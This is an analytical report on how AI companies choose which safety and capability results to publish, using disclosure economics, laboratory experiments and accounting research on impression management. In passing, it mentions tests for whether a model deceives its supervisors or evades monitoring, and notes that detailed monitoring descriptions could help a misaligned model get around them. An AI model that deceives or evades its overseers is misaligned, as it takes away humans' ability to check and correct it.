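# Reading AI companies' safety and capability claims as selective disclosure

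## What AI companies publish and what selective disclosure means

Selective disclosure means publishing some true information and withholding other relevant information, so that the choice shapes what readers believe. Any organisation that reports on itself does some of this, because nobody can publish everything. It matters more than usual with AI companies because much of what the public knows about the most advanced models comes from the firms that build and sell them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, choose which tests to run on a new model and which results to publish. Customers, investors and governments use those results to judge how good the model is and how dangerous it might be.

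### Six kinds of document

Most people see only the launch announcement, a web page or press release presenting a new model. Product and communications staff write it for customers, journalists and investors, and nobody outside the company has to check it before it is published. Some evidence suggests that companies sound more cheerful in press releases than elsewhere. *Accounting Narratives and Impression Management*, a survey of research on corporate reports by Brennan and Merkl-Davies, cites a finding that firms are less pessimistic in earnings press releases than in their managers' longer discussions of results.

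The announcement usually comes with a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards (some companies call it a model card). The company's researchers write it, and outside scientists, policy staff and competitors read it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reports that researchers at AI companies use each other's system cards for practical help with training and monitoring, but that the cards would be more helpful if they were more detailed.

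Outside checks on system cards are patchy. Companies invite evaluators to test some models, but according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for third-party audits of AI developers, they often mention those evaluators only in general terms and say little about the methods. Cards also vary widely in thoroughness. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. All but two had a card, but about a quarter had no safety-specific fields. How much a card covered safety depended mostly on the developer and hardly at all on the model's number of downloads. The researchers counted safety keywords, which measures how much developers wrote about safety but not the quality of their tests.

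In a safety framework, a company sets thresholds of measured ability or risk and promises what it will do when a model reaches them. Regulators, researchers and the company's own staff read it. Anthropic (2026) calls its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "a voluntary framework", and has revised it repeatedly since 2023. It posts the old versions, with marked-up comparisons for recent ones, so anyone can check how its promises have changed. It is much harder for outsiders to see whether the company keeps them.

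A risk report is a company's periodic written argument about how much danger its models pose and why. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, numbers the company's claims about misalignment (a model pursuing aims its makers did not intend), lists the limitations of the argument and explains the scope of its redactions. With Anthropic's permission, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed one section for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and the companies' claims about them, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report, and the terms let Anthropic veto or redact what they wrote, though it redacted nothing.

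A usage report describes what people do with a company's products and is written mostly for the general public and the press. The company chooses which cases to include. In its *Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic (2026) says that the World Health Organization's Africa office now uses Claude to produce its situation report on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour, a task that used to take up to a day. A journalist could check this with the office but couldn't learn from the same pages how many comparable projects failed. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, concedes in the foreword that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith".

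The securities filing is the most formal of the six. A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. Executives and lawyers prepare it for investors, and false statements in it carry legal penalties. It can contain figures that no launch announcement would include. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports quarterly revenue, the operating loss and a count of customers by size from Anthropic's amended filing of November 2026. But the filing is checked less thoroughly than its formality suggests. The quarterly statements were unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".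 Brennan and Merkl-Davies point out that auditors examine a company's financial statements and their notes, while most of the surrounding prose gets at best a check for consistency.

A company can give different pictures in two of these documents without contradicting itself. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic published a system card in which it judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met a threshold for AI doubling the pace of AI progress. The next day, in a second amendment to its filing, it told investors that the company had met that threshold. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true because the system card concerned a single model, while the filing rested on what Anthropic expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Someone who read only the system card would have missed the more important news.

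### Four kinds of claim

In any document, it helps to ask what kind of claim a sentence makes, because each kind needs different evidence. The examples below use an invented model called Aldra.

| Kind of claim | Invented example | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage: how much people use it | "Thirty million people use Aldra every week." | A definition of "use", and an auditor's count from the company's logs |
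| Capability: what it can do at its best | "Aldra solves 71 percent of the problems on a public coding test." | A rerun by outsiders on the same model with the same settings |
| Reliability: how consistently it succeeds across repeated tries and small changes to a task | "Aldra fills in a tax form correctly 98 times out of 100." | Many repeated runs, with the form slightly altered, and customers' records of errors |
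| Safety: how likely it is to cause serious harm | "The risk that Aldra helps someone build a weapon is low." | Tests with the safeguards off, determined attacks on the safeguards, and a reviewer who has seen the internal evidence |

Capability is different from reliability, though people often confuse them. A model that solves a hard problem once in ten tries is capable of solving it, but too unreliable for a firm that needs the right answer every time.

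Outsiders can verify a claim only if its wording makes clear what would prove it false and they have access to the material needed to check it. Many safety claims are too vague to meet the first condition. Chae and colleagues found developers relying on disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content" without explaining how they tested or which attacks defeated the safeguards. Cotra similarly considers the leading companies' claims about losing control of AI too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove.

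Other claims are precise, but outsiders cannot check them. 吕 (2026), in *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故*, reports that an unreleased Anthropic model scored 62.8 percent on CoBench, a set of 449 problems from the company's own research. Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the test, because both the problems and the model are internal. Outsiders can sometimes check usage claims, though only roughly. They cannot read a company's logs, but they may find substitute data, such as the figures 吕 cites from the payments firm Ramp on how many American businesses pay for each company's models.

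### Selection, presentation and lying

Impression management is a wider idea than selective disclosure. It means choosing the content or presentation of a report to influence how readers see the organisation. The term comes from social psychology, where the sociologist Erving Goffman described people as performing a version of themselves for an audience, and accounting researchers later applied it to companies. Leaving out a bad result is one way to manage impressions, but a company that discloses everything can still do so by printing the bad result on page 140 in a smaller chart.

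Neither practice proves bad faith. Merkl-Davies and Brennan (2007) ask in the subtitle of *Discretionary Disclosure Strategies in Corporate Narratives* whether what managers volunteer is "incremental information or impression management". In their later chapter, Brennan and Merkl-Davies add two possible explanations, hubris and making sense of events after the fact, which allow that a manager may believe the flattering version.

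A liar asserts something he believes to be false, and one contradictory fact can expose him, whereas selective disclosure survives fact-checking because each sentence is accurate. The line between the two can be narrow. In the energy company Enron's last annual report before its collapse, managers told shareholders that net income had reached a record $1.3 billion. Brennan and Merkl-Davies traced the number to an unaudited line, "net income before items impacting comparability", which appeared nowhere in the audited income statement. Calling the number "net income" was close to false, even though it had a real source.

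In this report, "selective disclosure" means that AI companies choose which facts to publish and which to withhold. Lawyers also use the phrase when a company shares important news with some people before the public. The SEC adopted Regulation FD in 2000 because it was worried that companies were giving favoured analysts and institutional investors early access to such news, including warnings of poor earnings.

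A company's published results can mislead readers who don't know how many tests it ran. Suppose a company runs twenty tests, its model does well on ten, and it publishes only those ten. The chance of getting exactly those ten in a random draw would be about one in 185,000, so a reader who takes them for a fair sample will reasonably but wrongly conclude that the model does well on nearly everything. To avoid this mistake, the reader would need to know that there were twenty tests, and only the company knows that. Economists have a theory of what to infer when a company doesn't disclose a result, but it works best when readers know that the result exists.

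A single true sentence can also disclose selectively. In its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that leading indicators pointed to faster AI progress "by less than a factor of 2", the threshold at which its policy applies. Zinner recounts that METR, which had read a private version of the report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in it. "Less than 2" is true of 1.97, but it would also be true of 1.1, and a reader would feel very differently about the two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's review but left the 1.97 in, which suggests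 it was not set on hiding the figure.

### Heavy on usage, light on quality

One pattern of selection is common enough to deserve its own name. Suppose Aldra's maker publishes this:

> Six months after launch, 30 million people use Aldra every week. Developers at 9,000 companies have written two billion lines of code with it, and the average customer now sends twice as many requests as in spring.

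Every word of the announcement may be true, but the reader still doesn't know how many of the two billion lines worked, or how many a programmer later had to rewrite. The extra requests might come from customers who trust Aldra with more of their work, or from customers who have to repeat their requests. The announcement gives many usage figures, which count how much people use a product, but no quality figures, which measure how well the product does its task, such as a success rate or the amount of rework needed. Real companies publish usage figures too. TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026) summarises a post in which OpenAI announced more than a billion active users and two million businesses.

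Usage figures are some evidence that a tool works, because people seldom keep paying for one that keeps failing them. A company that publishes usage figures but not success rates may not have measured success. A server counts requests automatically, but counting successes requires a definition of success and someone to judge each case.

### Why companies publish, and why they hold back

Customers want a product that works, so a company gains by showing them its best results. Investors are a more complicated audience. In December 2026, as OpenAI prepared to list its shares, its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the present value of expected future revenue would replace user numbers as the company's most important metric, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026). Brockman called weekly users a proxy one step away from revenue and warned that a public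 company's metrics would face closer scrutiny. OpenAI then had 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom 100 million paid.

Even bad news may appeal to investors. 吕 argues that when Anthropic revealed a stronger unreleased model and several safety failures shortly before its share sale, it was using risk to advertise performance. That is a guess about motive, and some of what Anthropic disclosed makes poor advertising. For example, Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that the company admitted leaving its bioweapon filters off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. By contrast, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that in its securities filing Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, noted that the filing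 still warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

Companies have conflicting incentives when they disclose information to regulators. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that companies want to show policymakers that they measure and control their risks. But a company that admits its models work internally with little human oversight may invite an inquiry. Openness about safeguards also reassures safety teams and board members, and a company that recruits researchers who worry about AI has a strong reason to look careful.

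Companies sometimes withhold information for reasons other than protecting their image. Publishing the questions and answers from a biological-weapons test could teach readers the dangerous knowledge it tests for. A full description of a company's monitoring would help an attacker, or a misaligned model, get around it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Charnock and colleagues give the example of figures on computing power, which a competitor might use to detect a new training run long before release. They add that some of the most informative tests are expensive and hard to run reliably, so a score may be missing because nobody ran the test.

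Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has withheld information for security or to avoid embarrassment. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies give the public a high-level summary and share sensitive details with regulators or trusted third parties under confidentiality agreements. Their proposal also suggests a rough way to tell the motives apart, because a company that withholds a figure even from a reviewer bound to secrecy needs a better explanation than fear of competitors. Charnock and colleagues accept, however, that no such arrangement fully removes a company's worry about revealing practices that would look bad.

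## When silence about a test result is bad news

Outsiders can draw a conclusion from a missing test result even if they don't know why the company withheld it. Economists developed the reasoning around 1980 for markets where sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Their central result, called unraveling, is that all but the worst sellers disclose their quality because buyers treat silence as bad news. This depends on conditions that AI companies often fail to meet, so a gap in a system card can be anything from strong evidence of a bad result to almost no evidence.

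### Five companies and one test

Suppose five companies have each run the same test on their own model. The scores are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Customers know the range and know that every company has a score, but each company's score is known only to that company. Customers pay more for a model they expect to be better. A company may publish its score or keep quiet, but it may not lie.

If all five keep quiet, customers can only assume the average, which is 3. They then underrate the companies with 4 and 5, so those two publish. Customers now know that any company still silent has a 1, a 2 or a 3, and they assume 2. This underrates the company with the 3, so it publishes too. The average of the remaining two is 1.5, so the company with the 2 also publishes. Customers now assume that the only silent company has a 1, and it gains nothing by confirming this.

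If companies and their customers can all follow the reasoning to its end, every company with a 2 or better publishes at once, without going through these rounds one after another.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that the result holds even for a monopolist whose customers will never deal with him again. He imagined a seller whose boxes hold anywhere from zero to 100 apples. If the label promises "at least six apples", a careful buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven. If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. Buyers assume the worst quality consistent with what the seller has told them, so the seller does best by telling them everything. Paul Milgrom published the same result in the same year.

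Grossman's rule works on vague statements as well as on silence. A reader who applied it to Anthropic's statement that AI progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" would have guessed a figure just under 2, close to METR's 1.97, though one case is weak evidence.

### What the argument takes for granted

Customers must be able to check what a company publishes, or all five companies would claim a 5. Grossman contrasts a doctor who names his medical school and the malpractice suits against him with one who says he is the best ulcer doctor in the world. Nobody can check the second claim, because the doctor hasn't explained what "best" means. Customers also can't check a score on a private problem set, such as Anthropic's CoBench.

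Publishing must also cost almost nothing, and customers must know that the company has a result to publish. Finally, customers must be sceptical enough to think about why a company is silent. If they assume that a missing score is average, the companies that scored 1 and 2 will be taken for average for as long as they stay silent.

In their research review *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) give a longer list of conditions. For example, products must differ along a single, well-defined dimension of quality, and buyers must know how much quality varies across the market. Dranove and Jin use this last condition to explain why no cigarette manufacturer wanted to publish the long-term harm of smoking, even though some cigarettes were less harmful than others. The maker of the safest cigarette would have beaten its rivals in the comparison, but it would also have taught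 smokers how dangerous all cigarettes were. An AI company whose model was less likely than others to escape human control might hesitate to publish its test results for the same reason, so its silence would not mean that it had the worst model.

Real markets seldom unravel completely. Before a 1990 US law made nutrition labels compulsory, many low-fat salad dressings carried one and most of the fattier dressings did not, which fits the theory. But the fat content of the unlabelled dressings varied widely, so a shopper who assumed that every unlabelled bottle was the fattiest would often have been wrong.

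### When publishing has a cost

In 1983 the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia examined what happens when disclosure is costly. The cost might be an auditor's fee, or the benefit competitors get from a published figure, which economists call a proprietary cost. In *Module 4*, a set of Duke University lecture slides, Jiang (2025) solves the model for quality that follows a bell curve. The algebra is easier if quality can be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely.

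Call a company's quality *x* and the cost of publishing *c*. Customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect.

1. A company that publishes receives *x* and pays *c*, so it ends up with *x* − *c*.
2. A company that stays silent receives the same price whatever its quality, because customers can't tell the silent companies apart. If publishing pays for one company, it therefore pays for every better one, so there must be a cut-off, *T*, above which companies publish.
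3. The silent companies are spread evenly between 0 and *T*. Their average quality is *T*/2, and that is the price of silence.
4. A company exactly at the cut-off does equally well either way, so *T* − *c* = *T*/2, which gives *T* = 2*c*.

If publishing costs 0.1, the worst fifth of companies stay silent. A company with a quality of 0.15 would end up with 0.05 if it published, but it gets 0.1 by staying silent. Companies below 0.1 would lose money by publishing even if customers paid nothing for an undisclosed product. Because customers do pay something, companies slightly better than 0.1 stay silent too, which raises the price of undisclosed products and leads still better companies to stay silent, until the cut-off reaches twice the cost. If the cost reaches 0.5, nobody publishes, because even the best company would end up with no more than the average.

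A small publication cost is therefore a weak excuse for silence. If publishing costs 5 percent of the difference in value between the worst product and the best, silence still implies that a company's product is in the bottom tenth. When an AI company says it withheld a result to protect trade secrets, a reader should ask how much a competitor could do with that result. Publishing the score on a public test that the company has already run costs little and reveals little, but publishing a full description of how the company monitors its models could be costly.

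A weakness of the model, which Smith notes as a common criticism in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, is that it assumes disclosure costs every company the same, however good its news. Sometimes good news is the most harmful to share. Competitors might learn from a record score that a new training method works, and criminals might learn from a high score on a biological-weapons test which model to use. Smith describes models in which good news for one company encourages others to enter its market. In some of these, only companies with middling results disclose, so the silent companies include the best as well as the worst.

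### When the company may have no result

Dye (1985) and Jung and Kwon (1988) gave the other classic explanation. Customers may not know whether a company has any evidence to publish, and a company without evidence can't prove that it has none. Jiang says investors then give silent companies the "benefit of doubt", which those with bad news can exploit.

Keep quality spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let publishing be free. Each company has a result with probability *p* and no result with probability 1 − *p*. As before, companies with results above some cut-off *T* publish. The silent companies are now a mixture:

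- A share 1 − *p* of all companies have no result. Nothing has sorted them, so their average quality is 1/2.
- A share *pT* have a result below the cut-off and are hiding it. Their average quality is *T*/2.

The price of silence is the average over both groups:

[(1 − *p*)/2 + *pT*²/2] ÷ [(1 − *p*) + *pT*]

A company exactly at the cut-off is indifferent, so this price must equal *T*. Multiplying out gives (1 − *p*)(1 − 2*T*) = *pT*². Adding (1 − *p*)*T*² to both sides turns this into (1 − *p*)(1 − *T*)² = *T*². Taking square roots and solving for *T* gives

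*T* = √(1 − *p*) ÷ (1 + √(1 − *p*))

If three companies in four have a result, then √(1 − *p*) is 1/2 and the cut-off is 1/3. Half of all companies stay silent, and half of those are hiding a result. Customers value every silent company's product at 1/3. A company hiding a result of 0.1 gets more than three times what its product is worth, at the expense of companies that never had a result, whose products are worth 1/2 on average.

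| Chance that a company has a result | Companies with a result below this stay silent | Share of silent companies that are hiding a result |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 90% |

As the chance that a company has a result approaches certainty, the cut-off falls to zero and the market unravels as in the five-company example. But the cut-off falls slowly, so even if only one company in a hundred lacks a result, the companies with the worst 9 percent of results can still hide them.

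The important number here is *p*, which readers can often estimate. Jiang infers that a company is more likely to release bad news as its earnings announcement approaches, because investors become surer that managers know the figures. Similarly, a reader can assume that an AI company has a score on a test if it ran the test on its previous model and all its competitors report their scores. Smith thinks the uncertain-evidence model suits drug companies, because outsiders can't predict when clinical trials will produce results. He is less sure that it suits profit forecasts, and asks, "How could a firm not have some worthwhile information about earnings?" An AI company's count of weekly users is like earnings, because its servers produce the number automatically. A months-long study of whether a model helps novices in a biology laboratory is more like a clinical trial.

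A good reputation also raises the cut-off for disclosure, because customers who already think well of a company assume a better result when it stays silent. An admired company may therefore withhold a result that an unknown company would publish. But Smith points out that if quality follows a bell curve and the whole curve shifts upwards, the cut-off and the results rise together, so the share of companies that disclose stays the same. This suggests that well-regarded companies set a higher standard for what they publish but don't publish less often.

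### Choosing not to test

These models treat having a test result as a matter of luck, but in practice a company decides whether to run the test. Matthews and Postlewaite studied that decision in 1985. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that might study side effects less if it had to disclose everything it found.

In the example above, suppose customers believe that nobody has tested, so they value a silent company at 1/2. A company that tests in private can publish a result above 1/2 and conceal a result below it. Half the time it publishes and is valued at 0.75 on average, and half the time it stays silent and is valued at 0.5, so its average is 0.625. Testing is worth up to an eighth of the quality range to the company because it can conceal bad results. Customers would eventually notice that companies were testing, and would then value silent companies at less than 1/2.

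If the law requires the company to publish whatever it finds, a test earns it 0.75 half the time and 0.25 the other half. That averages 0.5, which it could get without testing. If the test costs anything, a company that cares only about the price will not run it. A duty to publish results can therefore leave the public with fewer results, unless there is also a duty to test.

AI companies have other reasons to test, since engineers need to find faults and large customers ask for evidence. The worry is greatest for tests that could produce only unwelcome news, such as whether a model can deceive the people supervising it. Charnock and colleagues pointed out that some of the most informative tests are expensive, so cost can be a company's real reason for skipping them or a convenient excuse. The formula above treats untested products as average, which is right only if companies skip tests for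 reasons unrelated to the likely result. A reader who believes a company avoided a test because it feared the result should think worse of the untested model than the formula suggests.

### How people read silence in the laboratory

All of this assumes that readers are sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) tested whether they are in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. At Harvard Business School, 324 people, mostly undergraduates, played a game for 45 rounds. In each round a computer paired a sender with a receiver and drew a secret number from 1 to 5, each equally likely. The sender saw the number and could report it or skip, but could not lie. The receiver then guessed the number, in steps of one half. Receivers earned more the closer the guess was to the number, and senders earned more the higher the guess was.

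The set-up left senders almost no excuse for silence. Reporting was free, and receivers knew that a blank screen meant the sender had seen the number and chosen not to report it. In theory, senders should report any number from 2 up, and receivers should treat a blank screen as a 1.

Senders behaved partly as the theory predicts. They reported 4s and 5s more than 90 percent of the time and 3s about 80 percent of the time, but they reported only 44.5 percent of 2s and 11.0 percent of 1s.

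Receivers were too generous in their guesses. The researchers ran three versions of the game. In one, people kept the same role throughout and never learned how their guesses had turned out. In another, they also got no feedback, but the computer randomly reassigned roles each round. In the third, roles changed and everyone saw the true number after each round.

| Version of the game | Average guess after silence | True average after silence | Overestimate |
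|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback, fixed roles | 2.24 | 1.73 | 0.51 |
| No feedback, changing roles | 2.28 | 1.80 | 0.48 |
| Feedback, changing roles | 1.90 | 1.68 | 0.22 |

Many senders hid 2s and a few hid 3s, so a receiver who always guessed 1 would have been too low. The true average of the hidden numbers is therefore a fairer standard than the theoretical answer of 1, and receivers guessed too high even by that standard.

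When Jin and colleagues asked senders afterwards what receivers had guessed on average after a blank screen, senders in the two versions without feedback answered 2.27 and 2.14, close to the actual average. If receivers guess about 2.25, a sender with a 2 earns slightly more by hiding it. So senders who hid their 2s were responding correctly to receivers who weren't suspicious enough.

In the versions without feedback, receivers believed that senders reported 2s only about 27 percent of the time, when the real figure was about 42 percent. They also underestimated how often senders reported 3s. Because they thought senders with middling numbers often kept quiet, they underestimated how likely a blank screen was to mean a low number. Many of these receivers had played as senders themselves and had withheld low numbers for profit.

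Neither higher stakes nor feedback helped receivers. The researchers had one group play an extra round for ten times the money, and receivers lost about the same share of their possible earnings as before. After the 45 rounds, the researchers showed other groups how often senders in their session had reported and withheld each number, but guesses in the next five rounds didn't improve. In a larger version, with 84 new people and secret numbers from 1 to 10, receivers again guessed too high after silence, averaging 3.4 when the true average was 2.6.

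Immediate feedback on each guess made receivers' guesses more accurate. In the last 15 rounds with feedback, receivers guessed 1.50 on average, and the true average was 1.46. Among players who kept the same role and had no feedback, the gap between the average guess and the true average was no smaller at the end than at the beginning.

Most receivers were either almost fully sceptical or almost fully naive. If this pattern holds outside the laboratory, an AI company could gain by withholding a poor result even when every expert noticed the omission, provided that enough customers or voters didn't.

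Playing a game with numbers is very different from deciding which model to buy. The players were anonymous, so senders had no reputation to protect, and nobody could consult an expert. Jin and colleagues discuss earlier experiments that came closer to full unraveling, in which several buyers bid against each other for an item. Professional evaluators may also do better than undergraduates. But the finding about feedback is discouraging for readers of AI companies' claims. A programmer who uses a model every day soon discovers whether it is worse than its published scores suggested, but a reader who assumes that a missing safety result was probably fine may never learn what it was.

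### When the best stay silent

A careful reader can also be too suspicious. In October 2011, Maricopa County in Arizona began offering restaurants a hygiene grade of A, B, C or D. When an inspector arrived unannounced, the manager decided whether the county would post the grade on its website. Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Incomplete Disclosure*, collected the records up to March 2013. (The economist Ginger Zhe Jin is an author of this study, the laboratory experiment and the review, so the three are not independent of one another.)

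Managers agreed to a posted grade at only 58 percent of inspections. The county also published violations and the grading rules, so the researchers could work out the grades of the restaurants that declined. Better restaurants disclosed more often, at 66 percent of those with an A, 49 percent of those with a B and 30 percent of those with a C or D. But 49 percent of the restaurants that declined would have received an A, so a diner who assumed every missing grade was a D would have avoided many clean restaurants.

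The pattern reversed among the A restaurants. Bederson and colleagues split them by the number of violations at their latest inspection. In the cleaner group, 60 percent agreed to disclose, compared with 67 percent in the group with more violations. Among restaurants with lower grades, the cleaner ones disclosed more often.

The researchers' preferred explanation is countersignaling, in which the best performers stand out by not trying to prove themselves. They borrow an example from job interviews. A brilliant candidate expects a glowing reference, so she can leave her good grades off her application. A fairly good candidate isn't sure what her referee will write, so she can't risk leaving hers out. If employers understand this, they may think better of the candidate who omitted her grades. In Maricopa, online reviews could serve as the reference, and A-grade restaurants with better reviews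 were less likely to disclose their grades.

Other explanations probably account for some of the silence. The manager had to decide before the inspection began, so a nervous manager might decline even if the kitchen was clean. Sometimes the manager wasn't there, and an employee may have gone with the default, which was no grade. Declining also hid very little, because anyone could work out the grade with one more click and some arithmetic. The researchers checked several of these possibilities and still found signs of countersignaling, but they accept that there was more than one reason for the silence. In the American Economic Association's *When less is more* (2018), Jin said the system left too much for consumers to infer.

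Countersignaling works only when a second source of information helps separate the best from the rest. AI companies have one for general ability, because customers can try a model and compare it with others. A company with an obviously strong model may leave an old, easy test out of its announcement because nobody doubts that the model would pass, so a reader shouldn't take the omission for a failure. Most safety results have no comparable second source. If a company doesn't say whether its model deceives its supervisors, it can't count on the public to assume the best, because readers have no independent evidence to support that assumption.

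### What to infer from one missing result

A reader can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out how much to infer from a missing result. Suppose the system card for Aldra, the invented model from the previous section, contains no result for a test of whether it can evade monitoring. Before opening the card, a reader thought there was a 30 percent chance that Aldra would do badly on this test. From the company's past behaviour, she estimates that it publishes 90 percent of its good results and 20 percent of its bad ones.

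Imagine 1,000 models in Aldra's position, all tested. Of these, 300 do badly, and the company withholds 240 of the bad results. The other 700 do well, and it leaves out 70 of those results, perhaps for lack of space. Of the 310 missing results, 240 are bad, so the absence of Aldra's result raises the chance that it did badly from 30 percent to 77 percent.

Now suppose there was only a 50 percent chance that the company ran the test. Assume for the moment that its decision didn't depend on how well the model would have done.

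| Out of 1,000 models | Would do badly | Would do well | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tested | 150 | 350 | 500 |
| Tested, result withheld | 120 | 35 | 155 |
| **All with no published result** | **270** | **385** | **655** |

Of the 655 models with no published result, 270 (41 percent) would do badly on the test. The same omission is now weak rather than strong evidence of poor performance, only because the reader is unsure whether a result exists.

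If she instead estimated that every model was tested but the company published only half of its good results, silence would again raise the chance of a bad result to just 41 percent. Readers can infer little from a missing result when a company seldom publishes anything. A missing result is the strongest evidence of bad news when the company usually reports good news promptly.

A company's reasons for not testing also affect how much silence should raise a reader's estimate of the chance of a bad result. Suppose its engineers can roughly predict the result, and they run the test on 70 percent of the models that would do well but only 30 percent of those that would do badly. Silence then raises the reader's estimate from 30 percent to 52 percent. Even an honest statement that the company never ran the test would raise it to 50 percent.

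All these percentages come from invented inputs, and real readers would dispute each of them. But in the example where testing was a coin toss, the company could settle most of the uncertainty without revealing the score by adding a sentence to the system card saying whether it ran the test. The reader's estimate would rise from 41 to 77 percent if the company said it had run the test, and return to 30 percent if it said it hadn't. Whether a company ran a test is therefore worth disclosing even when it has good reasons to keep the result secret.

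Companies that never ran the test would gain by saying so if readers believed them. If they all did, any company that stayed silent would reveal that it was hiding a result, and the market would unravel after all. But while a company can prove that it ran a test by producing the records, it can't easily prove that it didn't unless it follows a practice such as registration, which means recording a planned test before anyone knows the result.

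## How true statements are arranged to make a good impression

Companies can shape what readers believe by what they emphasize and how they word it, as well as by what they leave out. Accounting researchers have studied how companies present information since the 1970s, mainly in annual reports and press releases. They compare managers' prose with the company's audited accounts. If the prose is much more cheerful than the accounts, the managers may be trying to manage readers' impressions. AI companies are harder to study this way because there are no audited accounts to compare with a system card.

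### Seven strategies

Merkl-Davies and Brennan grouped the research under seven strategies. Two of them, hard-to-read text and persuasive language, make bad news less noticeable. Four make good news more prominent, and the last assigns credit and blame. Some of the strategies change only how the information looks. But a company that picks its themes, comparisons, performance numbers or explanations also decides what to leave out, so those choices are also selective disclosure.

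The findings in the table come from studies that Merkl-Davies and Brennan reviewed. The last column applies each strategy to Aldra, the invented model. These examples are analogies, though researchers have looked for persuasive language and choice of themes in AI companies' own writing.

| Strategy | How it works | An accounting finding | Possible form in a launch post or system card |
|---|---|---|---|
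| Hard-to-read text | Long words and sentences make bad news tiring to extract | US firms with lower earnings wrote harder annual reports, but other studies disagree | The worst safety result sits in a paragraph of unexplained jargon (analogy) |
| Persuasive language | Tone and phrasing soften the news | Reports on US mutual funds with mixed returns were less direct than reports on the best funds | "We continue to make progress on accuracy" replaces an error rate (analogy; partly documented) |
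| Good themes | Good news gets more words than bad | British and Spanish press releases used more positive than negative keywords, even after allowing for performance | Five paragraphs on coding and one line on mistakes (analogy; partly documented) |
| Visual and structural emphasis | Good news comes first, in bold or more than once | MBA students who read a president's letter relied most on whatever came first | A chart of the best score opens the post, and the worst score is in an appendix (analogy) |
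| Flattering comparisons | The company picks a weak reference point | In a study of Australian firms' share-price graphs, 87 percent of firms beat the comparison they showed | The post compares Aldra with a rival's older model (analogy) |
| Choice of performance number | The company picks the best of several true measures | US firms that published their own version of profit mostly chose one above the official figure | The post gives the success rate within ten tries and omits the rate on the first try (analogy) |
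| Credit and blame | Managers claim successes and put failures down to outside causes | British chairmen did this whether profits were rising or falling | Aldra's accuracy comes from "our training methods", its errors from "unusual prompts" (analogy) |

The evidence on persuasive language in AI comes from two essays, published within weeks of each other in late 2024 by Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Barkett (2026) compares them in *The Compulsory Imaginary* and argues that both men use the same underlying rhetorical strategy to claim authority for their companies over the future of the technology. But readers expect a chief executive's essay to be persuasive, and we can infer little from these two about how the same companies write system cards.

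The choice of themes is better documented. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. In 2024 alone, "safe" and related words appeared 687 times and "risk" 386 times. Only 16 of the 424 articles contained any form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. OpenAI filed 52 research articles under "Ethics & Safety", but "ethics" appeared in the text of only seven.

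This shows that OpenAI prefers one vocabulary to another, but the preference is less clearly flattering, since "risk" has negative connotations. Counting words can also mislead. An article can discuss unfair treatment at length without using the word "ethics." "Policy" appeared 143 times in 2017, but that probably doesn't mean OpenAI was focused on government that year, because in machine learning a policy is a system's rule for choosing its next action.

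Companies often combine strategies. Brennan and Merkl-Davies give the example of a British company that announced "Group trading profit up £60 million (19.2%) to £373.2 million" in a press release. The company's audited accounts contained ten profit figures, of which this was the second largest. The largest had risen by only 16.8 percent, which may be why the company didn't use it. A reader could look up the other nine figures, but may not be able to find the benchmark scores that an AI company leaves out.

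### Enron's letter to shareholders

Enron's letter for 2000, the year before it collapsed, shows how a company can report activity instead of performance. Its managers called the year "a success by any measure" and then reviewed four businesses. They reported a 59 percent rise in physical deliveries for wholesale energy, the largest of the four. They cited a record total contract value for retail energy and a sharp increase in transactions for broadband. They mentioned earnings only for the pipelines, the oldest business, and gave no figure.

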